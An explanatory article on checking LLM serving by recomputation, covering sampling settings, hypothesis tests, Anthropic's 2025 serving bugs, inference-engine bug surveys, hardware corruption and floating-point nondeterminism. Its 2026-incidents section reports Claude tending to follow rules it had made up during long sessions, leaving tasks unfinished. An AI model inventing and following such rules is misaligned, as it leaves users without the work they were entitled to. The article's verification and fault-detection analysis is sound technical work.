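# Checking LLM inference by recomputation: detecting serving bugs, quantisation and tampering

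## How a language model is served, and what recomputing its output means

A large language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. The software around it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The result depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and on many settings in the software. Most users of the largest models send requests to a company's server, and the company tells them which model answered.

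In reference recomputation, a verifier checks that claim by running a served request again on an implementation it trusts to be correct, called the reference, and comparing the results. The verifier may be the company that served the request, one of its customers or a third party. If the served text came from a different model, a coarser number format or a faulty program, the two computations should disagree. The difficulty is distinguishing that disagreement from the small differences that arise between two correct runs.

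### One request through a server

A chat application sends the server a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant. The model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. A chat template therefore joins the messages into one string, with control tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, and a tokeniser converts the string into numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for an open-source model library, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Both descend from the same base model, but they use different control tokens, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. Smaller mistakes also do harm, such as adding a start token that the template already contains or leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may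 continue the user's message instead of answering it. The server might not report an error in any of these cases, because the model continues whatever sequence it receives.

The request then joins a queue. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, repeatedly chooses which requests to run, runs the model on them, and appends the new tokens (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). Each request goes through two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in one or a few passes. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the server keeps these in memory as the KV cache because later tokens need them. In the second phase, decode, the model produces the output one token at a time. Each decode pass processes only the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

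That cache can take up more memory than a single chip has. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads per layer, D the dimension of each head, S the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. For a model of 70 billion parameters with 80 layers, 8 heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for one request of 128K tokens. Much serving software exists to store, share or shrink this cache. One common device is prefix caching: when two prompts begin with the same text, the server computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them.

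Every pass ends in a list of logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Software turns them into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T),

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the leading tokens and one above 1 spreads it out. In vLLM, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding: the server always takes the highest-scoring token. Two filters then commonly narrow the choice. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p goes down the list from the most probable token until the probabilities add up to p, and drops the rest. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* illustrates this with tokens A, B and C at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the server picks A or B and never C.

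These settings interact, so the order in which they are applied matters as well as their values. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two reach only 0.88. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002. The first two now exceed 0.9, so the third token is excluded. If the server applies a temperature of 0.5 before the filter and the verifier applies it afterwards, the verifier will accept the third token, which the server could never have produced.

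The server then draws one of the surviving tokens at random. It uses a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed stream of random-looking numbers, so the same logits and seed give the same token. Most engines use the seed to add noise to each logit and pick the token with the highest sum. The server appends the token and repeats the process until it draws the end-of-sequence token, reaches a length limit or produces a stop string specified by the user.

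A verifier has to know all of these settings, including the ones the user left alone. By default, vLLM uses temperature 1, applies neither filter and sets no seed. It can also penalise repeated tokens and raise or lower the scores of specified tokens, and each of these options changes the distribution the server samples from. Gordic describes two further features that alter the decoding step. Guided decoding sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity so that the output fits a required format. In speculative decoding, a method that needs less compute proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in one pass. The accept-or-reject rule preserves the large model's distribution but uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling, so a verifier would have to reproduce that procedure too.

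### Sharing and shrinking the computation

Serving one request at a time would waste most of the hardware. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of LLM serving, starts from the fact that a single decode step reads the entire model from memory to produce one token. Servers therefore process many requests together, so that they share each read. In continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch after every token step, so the set of requests processed alongside any one request changes many times while its answer is generated.

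Models too large for one chip have to run on several. Tensor parallelism divides the work inside each layer among chips, which then combine their partial results. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip its own group of layers. Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains subnetworks called experts and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying inference by recomputation, points out that when an expert can take only a limited number of tokens, the routing of one user's tokens may depend on other users' requests.

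Quantisation means storing numbers or computing with them in fewer bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill about 140 GB at 16 bits per number, the usual starting point, and about 35 GB at 4 bits, plus some overhead. An operator can quantise the weights, the intermediate values and the KV cache independently, so "the model at 8 bits" can mean several different computations. Providers can legitimately serve quantised models if they advertise them as such, but a host might run one while charging for the full version, to save memory and computation. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for inference that anyone can verify, lists this among the attacks it has to withstand, and notes that small rounding errors at each position can accumulate over a long sequence.

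### Recomputation as a hypothesis test

The most direct check is to run the request again and require an identical result, which works whenever an honest run can produce only one result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) makes this point about quantised model files rather than served text. If every honest conversion of a model produces the same file, comparing hashes (short digital fingerprints of the files) exposes any alteration. But when honest conversions differ between environments, a mismatch no longer implies tampering, and the smallest edit a verifier can detect grows with the range of environments it must allow.

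Served text is usually the harder case. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of additions, which varies with batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same request can therefore give different numbers at different times on a healthy server. Such differences between correct runs are called benign noise, and the verifier has to determine whether a disagreement is larger than this noise would produce.

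Karvonen and colleagues frame this as a hypothesis test. It begins with a full specification of the computation the provider should have run: the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. In practice, the specification should also include the prompt template. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the specification and any discrepancy comes from benign noise. The alternative is that the provider departed from it, for example by using the wrong weights, undeclared quantisation or a different temperature. A large discrepancy is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it does not show how the provider departed from the specification.

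The verifier feeds the prompt and the served output to the reference as one sequence. Since the whole text already exists, the reference can process it like a prompt and compute the logits for all positions at once, whereas the server had to compute them one position at a time. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, so checking an output takes less time than generating it. The verifier scores each served token by how far it is from what the reference would have produced, then combines many scores into one test statistic, for example by averaging them. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the verifier flags the batch. The verifier needs many tokens because a single one is weak evidence. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens from correct runs match the reference exactly, and even a mildly misconfigured model often matches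 on over 95%.

The verifier calibrates the threshold by producing outputs under the specification on hardware it trusts, scoring them in the same way, and recording how high the scores go. It may include several configurations that it regards as correct, such as different chips or different ways of splitting the model. Karvonen and colleagues flag a provider only when its scores are worse than those in this calibration set. Unusually close agreement with the reference is no reason for suspicion, because it occurs when the provider's hardware happens to match the verifier's.

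Suppose a verifier takes batches of 1,000 tokens and counts how many differ from the reference's choice at the same position with the same seed. Five batches from a sound server have 8, 10, 11, 13 and 17 mismatches. Five from a faulty server have 12, 16, 19, 22 and 25. We can judge the test by its false-positive rate, which is the share of sound batches it flags, and its detection rate, which is the share of faulty batches it flags.

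| Flag a batch if its score exceeds | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 15 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 18 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

No threshold separates the two groups cleanly, and a stricter one trades missed faults for fewer false alarms. A single number that does not depend on the threshold is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores worse than a randomly chosen sound one. Here there are 25 such pairs and the faulty batch scores higher in 22, so the AUC is 0.88. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve": the same number is the area under a plot of detection rate against false-positive rate.)

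The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms for any operator to choose, so two tests with the same AUC can perform quite differently where false alarms are rare. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report the AUC at a false-positive rate of 1%. An AUC also applies only to the fault, honest pool and batch size used to measure it. Larger batches average out more of the noise, so a test that seems useless on 100 tokens may work well on 5,000.

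### Who runs the check, and what they can see

Providers have reason to check their own inference, because the same model may run on very different hardware. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic on serving its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and on bugs whose symptoms varied by platform. The bugs, which Anthropic had already described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, intermittently degraded Claude's answers. A provider checking its own inference has the weights and can log whatever it likes. Bugs are also easier to catch than a dishonest host, which might adapt to the check.

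Many companies run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, on their own hardware and sell access to them. *TOPLOC* (2025), which presents another verification method, notes that customers have to trust the host to serve the advertised model without undisclosed changes. But customers can also download the same weights and set up their own reference. The last of the three users is the outside auditor, who has no stake in the traffic and might be a researcher, a regulator or a participant in a decentralised network. An auditor's access depends almost entirely on what the provider agrees to hand over.

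| | Provider checking itself | Customer of an open-weight host | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, by download | If public, or if the provider grants access |
| Served text | All of it | Own requests | Own test requests, or logs from the provider |
| Logits from the server | Yes | A few per token, if the host returns them | As for a customer, or more by agreement |
| Seeds | Yes | If the host accepts a seed with the request | As for a customer, or by agreement |
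| Internal states | Yes, if the server saves them | Only if the host sends them | Only by agreement |

The comparison a verifier can make depends on what it can access. With only the weights and the text, it can compute the probability that the reference model assigns to the served tokens, but many different answers would be acceptable. Having the seed narrows this to nearly one acceptable token at each position, provided the host also discloses how its software turns a seed into random numbers. A verifier without a seed can request temperature 0, which involves no random draw. If the server provides logits, the verifier can compare the scores themselves. Comparing internal states, the intermediate values inside the model, is more sensitive still, but the server has to save and send them, usually in compressed form.

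All of these comparisons require the model's weights, since the reference cannot be run without them. Karvonen and colleagues note that providers of closed-weight models can use the method on their own traffic, and users can apply it to open models, but an outsider cannot verify a closed one. A customer of a closed model can still collect answers and test whether their distribution shifts from month to month, but this only compares the service with its own past, so it would miss a fault present from the first day. An auditor can get around the restriction only with the provider's cooperation, for instance permission to run the reference on the provider's premises, where the weights already are.

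## The silent faults a check has to catch

With a silent fault, the server keeps running but returns worse answers than the model should have given. This is harder to notice than a crash, which makes the request fail. Three bugs of this kind degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic documented them unusually well, publishing the dates, the affected models and much of the mechanism, so it is possible to work out what recomputation would have found.

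### Anthropic's three bugs

The first bug began on August 5, when some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic does not explain how those servers differed or why they answered short requests badly.

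Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and had extended the fix to every platform by September 18.

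On August 25 Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. An English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug affected.

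The third bug came with new code for choosing tokens, deployed on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic's account gives both dates). Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again doesn't give the share of requests affected. The bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when greedy decoding should have picked it.

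The cause was mixed number formats. The models computed next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates model code into instructions for the chip, may by default run some operations in 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have produced the same most probable token could therefore use differently rounded numbers.

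As a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010. In this range bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, so the 16-bit copy is rounded to 0.4004. If one operation sets the cut-off at the highest 32-bit probability, 0.4010, and another keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit copies reach it, the most likely token is dropped.

Anthropic added a workaround for the temperature-0 case. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had resolved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. The servers used an approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. It should have made mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the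 most probable token. The same code worked correctly on a CPU. On TPUs its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic rolled the new code back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled the code back for Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the bug there. It then switched to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

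### Why the usual checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and used canary releases, in which a small group gets the new software first. The evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

An average benchmark score would have moved little. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouted requests score 10 percentage points lower. The average falls by 0.08 points if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 1.6 points if 16% are. The sampling error of a single run is about 1.3 points. The score would fall at all only if the benchmark questions went through the production router. Anthropic began running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems only in response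 to the incident.

Anthropic does not explain why the canary releases missed the bugs, but its account suggests two possible reasons. The misrouting became widespread only after a load-balancing change more than three weeks later, and the top-k fault occurred only at particular batch sizes, which a small canary group may never have produced.

Users noticed the problems, but their reports showed no single cause. In early August the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Later, each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and many users had no trouble. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not at first connect them to that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from the examples they needed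 to reproduce the bugs. An automated replay could help find bugs with less loss of privacy by returning only scores to the engineers, although some system would still have to hold the text.

### What a replay would have found

Anthropic does not report replaying served requests against a reference, so we can only infer from the mechanisms it describes what such a check would have found.

Whether recomputation would have caught the misrouted requests depends largely on how the long-context servers differed. If their settings changed the logits, the reference would have disagreed with the served tokens throughout the answer, and a single long conversation could have supplied thousands of tokens of evidence. Averaging over all traffic would have hidden this. Suppose 2% of tokens mismatch on the correct servers and 5% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises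 from 2% to only 2.024%, and in the worst hour it reaches 2.48%. If the verifier scores each server separately, it can compare 5% with 2%. Sticky routing gathered the bad answers into the same conversations, which would have made scoring easier, but a small sample of conversations could have missed them all.

A verifier that copied the configuration of whichever server handled the request would also have hidden the fault, because its reference would have reproduced the misrouting. It could have made a similar mistake by including the long-context servers in the honest pool for every request. They were a legitimate configuration for long requests, but their bad scores on short ones would then have been treated as normal.

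A Thai word in an English answer is a single very large disagreement. The reference might give that token a probability of one in a billion, and with top-p at 0.99, a value Anthropic describes as typical, it would exclude the token. The rest of the answer could still look normal, because a replay conditions the reference on the served text, including the stray word. One token at one in a billion adds about 20.7 to the total negative log-probability, which raises the average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.02. The verifier therefore has to check the worst tokens as well as the average. If it caps extreme scores to limit outliers, the stray word may count no more than an ordinary mismatch. Syntax errors would have been harder to catch, because a misplaced bracket can be fairly probable.

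The top-k fault arose after the model had computed its logits, so a verifier comparing logits or internal states could have found close agreement while users were getting the wrong tokens. Comparing tokens would have worked best at temperature 0 or with a known seed, because the reference would then have picked the token that the server dropped. Without a seed, a second-choice token is not suspicious on its own. If the reference gives the leading token a probability of 0.9 at each of ten positions, a sound server will pick a different token at a given position 10% of the time, but at all ten only once in ten billion. Because the fault was intermittent, the evidence would have built up more slowly than in this example.

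Replay does have an advantage with this kind of bug because it scores the tokens that the user actually received, so the verifier does not need to recreate the batch size or the surrounding operations that triggered it. Sending the same prompt to a quiet test server might well have produced a sound answer. But the reference also has to reflect intended changes. Anthropic notes that exact top-k can slightly alter which tokens near the top-p threshold are kept, so a reference that still used the old sampler might have flagged the repair as a fault.

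### Incidents disclosed in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three product changes and states that the API was not affected. On March 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, or how much the model works through a problem before answering, because some users were waiting too long. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it began deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the post as quoted by software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic also edited the system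 prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to make answers less wordy.

Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users again reported very different symptoms. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes Anthropic as saying that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues."

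A replay would probably have passed all of these requests, because the model responded correctly to the input and settings it received. A check can catch such a fault only if the specification covers how the product builds the input and the verifier rebuilds that input from the original conversation.

Some silent changes are deliberate. For the first two days after it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic applied hidden limits to certain requests about developing advanced language models, then withdrew them on June 10. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the aim was to stop people using Claude to develop other models, and that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic later said it was wrong not to tell users. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, lists the possible methods as rewriting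 the prompt, adding vectors to steer the model's behaviour, and further tuning its parameters, and gives Anthropic's estimate that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic.

An internal replay might have flagged these limits, but not if Anthropic's engineers had written them into the specification, because the served output would then have matched. Recomputation would also pass a model that behaves badly when it runs correctly. Arbus attributed some later complaints about unfinished tasks to Claude's tendency to follow rules it had made up during long sessions, and a reference with the same weights would have the same tendency.

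### How common silent faults are

Public bug reports for open-source engines give a broader picture than any one company's disclosures. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs reported up to December 1, 2024 in five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. About 65% were crashes. Over 35% had other symptoms, but these included hangs, slow responses and features that did not work. Unexpected output accounted for 13% of all the bugs, and for 121 of the 664 that appeared during serving.

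In 102 of those cases the fault was in the output tokens. A reader would notice garbled characters (37 cases) and incoherent text (20). In another 17 the output differed between environments or optimisations even with all randomness switched off, which nobody can detect without comparing runs. Some bugs would also interfere with a verifier's method. In one, vLLM failed to keep the random-number generator in step across the chips of a pipeline, so a check that relied on the seed would have compared different random draws.

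Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, searched for silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine. They found 90 and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored lower on benchmarks. Other symptoms included nonsense or endless repetition, different results for identical inputs, and malformed structured output.

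| Cause of the silent error | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic of the serving engine | 30.6% |
| Definition or configuration of the model, including chat templates | 25.5% |
| Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on the chip | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

These shares fit counts out of 98 rather than 70, so the survey seems to list some errors under more than one cause. The precision cases involved no mistake in the program's logic. Rounding alone made the output worse, so a verifier cannot assume that every rounding difference is harmless. In about half of the 70 cases, developers compared the engine with another framework, a manual form of the recomputation that Gu and colleagues set out to automate. This work can be slow. Developers spent months misdiagnosing one bug that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30%.

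Both surveys count only the faults that somebody noticed and reported. Standard tests can miss even a change that affects every token. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) tested quantised versions of several open-weight models. The quantised models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions, but a judge model found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers. Ferrara is less certain that stronger compression increases the stereotyping, so the result is better evidence about the tests, which mostly use short exchanges, than about how much harm quantisation does. Ferrara also found that precision labels understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14, so a specification that only says "4-bit" is too vague to check against.

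### Faulty hardware

A chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is rare on any one device but more frequent across a large fleet. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of the failures. That is about one case every eight days.

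Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before deployment had exposed only a quarter of the cases they tracked, and 40% surfaced about a year into service. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal. ByteDance found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, because the errors depended on the operation, the number format and the values being processed. To reproduce the errors, the researchers had to rerun the exact workload in which they were first detected. Some devices gave a wrong result on every replay, and others as rarely as once in a hundred million. Detailed monitoring could also change how the fault behaved, as with Anthropic's top-k bug, and it lowered the error rate on two GPUs.

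All of this evidence comes from training, and serving may expose different defects. Zheng and colleagues tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication in several formats. All four were correct in the 16-bit formats that servers commonly use, but two failed on 8-bit integers, which some quantised models rely on. Four devices are too few to estimate a failure rate for 16-bit or 8-bit serving. If a defective chip serves requests, a verifier has the best chance of finding it by running the reference on other chips and comparing scores device by device. But on one GPU the errors were smaller than a thousandth, and the verifier might not be able to distinguish errors that small from benign noise.

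Memory can also hold a wrong value. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in vLLM's prefix cache. They ran 2,400 trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, covering all 16 bit positions of a bf16 number. Flips in 13 of the 16 positions often changed the output but almost always left it coherent. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The errors affected only requests that began with the text whose cache was damaged, and they continued at a steady rate for the 100 requests the researchers followed.

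These faults were simulated, with the bit chosen freely. Nobody has shown that an attacker could physically reach a chosen block of this kind, and vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed safeguard because they did not find the threat plausible in current deployments. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that the bits would be just as sensitive to accidental memory errors. A replay could detect the damage only if the reference recomputed the opening text, since reading it from the same cache would carry the error over. The smallest changes would probably still go undetected. Once the served text diverges, the reference continues from that text, so a whole rewritten paragraph may contain only one or two mismatched tokens.

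### Classes of fault

A verifier should group the scores according to how far a fault spreads. Some faults belong to more than one class. The top-k bug, for instance, affected individual tokens, but only at certain batch sizes.

| Fault affects | Examples | Likely sign in a replay | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | Undeclared quantisation, wrong weights, a faulty kernel | More mismatches in all answers | The same fault in the reference, or an honest pool that is too broad |
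| Rare tokens | Corrupted probabilities on TPUs, a dropped leading token | Isolated large disagreements, or leading tokens missing too often | Averages, capped scores, or comparing only logits |
| Some requests | Misrouting to long-context servers, a damaged shared cache | High scores in certain conversations or after a certain opening text | Averages over all traffic, or a reference that reuses the server's cache or settings |
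| Only some servers or loads | A defective GPU, top-k errors at certain batch sizes | Scores that vary with the device or batch size | No record of which server handled the request, or tests run only at low load |

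## Why an honest rerun gives different numbers, and when it can be made identical

Between 1 and 2, the bf16 format can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. A processor that stores its results in bf16 rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. This is just past the midpoint between 1 and 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

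Both orders are legitimate, and neither gives the exact sum. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). Using more digits makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it. With 32-bit numbers the two orders above agree, but the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still changes by one unit in the last place when the order changes.

A language model computes many sums, some with thousands of terms. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains that GPUs keep the running total of a matrix multiplication in 32 bits and round to bf16 when they store it. The error in any one sum is therefore usually smaller than in the example, but it can still change the stored value to a neighbouring bf16 number, and every later layer then works from that value.

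### Why the order changes

Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab argue that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish does not explain why reruns of a language model differ, although this is a common explanation. The order would matter if the cores added their results to a shared total as they finished, an operation called an atomic add, but the kernels that run a model forwards almost never use atomic adds. Usually there is enough work to give each core whole sums of its own. Where a kernel does divide a sum among cores, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order. When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

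When Horace He multiplied one row of a matrix alone instead of together with 2,047 others, the result for that row changed. With many rows, each core can compute complete sums. With only a few, that would leave most cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end, which changes the sequence of roundings. In a server, the number of rows depends on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The server would repeat its results exactly if all its traffic were repeated exactly, but a user can't control the other traffic. Batch size affects results on CPUs and TPUs too.

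To measure the effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

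Cankaya's tests on unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software support this account. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results as long as the GPU model, software, number format, kernels and tensor parallelism stayed the same, even on different physical cards at two cloud companies. The results usually changed with the number of other requests in the batch but not with their text. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave the same result. In prefill, batch size did not affect the results for sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens.

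Some quantised models are exceptions. Cankaya found that ExLlama, a 4-bit-style integer kernel in vLLM, uses atomic adds, so repeated runs of Qwen3-8B diverged with it but not with the alternative Marlin kernel. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes another exception in models that turn text into vectors for search. The 8-bit method it tested chooses one scale for the whole batch, so the contents of the other inputs affect the result. Values changed by up to 0.03, compared with about 0.0001 for 16-bit numbers on a GPU and 0.0000001 for 32-bit ones. A verifier of a quantised service needs to know which kernel the service uses as well as how many bits.

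### Differences between chips, software and routing

Cankaya also ranked the sources of disagreement. Number format has the largest effect, followed by the choice of attention kernel and then the GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the difference between prefill and decode matter less. The effects roughly add up when several conditions change at once.

Different GPU models give different results because their matrix-multiplication circuits add numbers in different built-in orders. The circuits on an A100, for example, add eight bf16 products to the running total at a time. GPUs also use fast approximations for functions such as exponentials, and Cankaya found that these could be off by up to two units in the last place. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can also change the results. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter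 model by 1–5% because the newer library used different kernels, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

Tensor parallelism adds another sum, over the chips' partial results. Two chips always get the same total, because a + b equals b + a even with rounding. With more than two, the order of addition can change the total. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that one standard method, in which the chips pass partial sums around a ring, uses an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem because the chips only pass finished values to each other. Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four GPUs arranged this way.

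Mixture-of-experts models can amplify a rounding difference. If two experts are almost tied in the router's scores, a tiny change can send a token through different weights. Cankaya ran several such models repeatedly under fixed conditions, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, and got identical results, so the routing is not random in itself. However, a log of batch sizes would not be enough to reproduce a run where limited expert capacity makes the routing depend on other requests.

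Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect of several of these conditions. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 legitimate configurations, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, varied most. In bf16, the standard deviation of its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, was about 9 percentage points. Part of this reflects the size of the test, which has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was about 1 point, but more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% when the model ran in 32 bits.

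### How one rounding difference becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences leave the chosen token unchanged. Suppose each logit can change by at most ε between two correct runs. The leading token can lose ε and the runner-up can gain ε, so under greedy decoding they can swap places only if the gap between them is no more than 2ε. If ε is 0.1, a swap is possible with a gap of 0.05 but not with a gap of 3.

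Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs diverged when one chose "know" and the other chose "have". The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. At temperature 1, the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring bf16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would have been enough to change which word was chosen. The same can happen when a server samples with a fixed seed, but the near-tie is then between the logits after random noise has been added.

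These near-ties are uncommon. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched greedy decoding with a deterministic reference on five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped, counting only positions up to the first difference in each answer, where both runs still had the same preceding text. For the four ordinary Llama and Qwen models, the other run's token was always among the top three candidates. For the fifth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the other run's token was outside the top 50 in about 10% of flips, which is hard to explain by near-ties alone.

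Even a low flip rate affects most long answers. If 0.5% of tokens flipped independently, no flip would occur in about 37% of 200-token answers and fewer than 1% of 1,000-token answers. After a flip, the two runs continue from different texts, so later tokens may differ for reasons other than rounding. Gond and colleagues generated 350 answers one at a time, then again while the server was handling other requests. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most differed again almost immediately after it.

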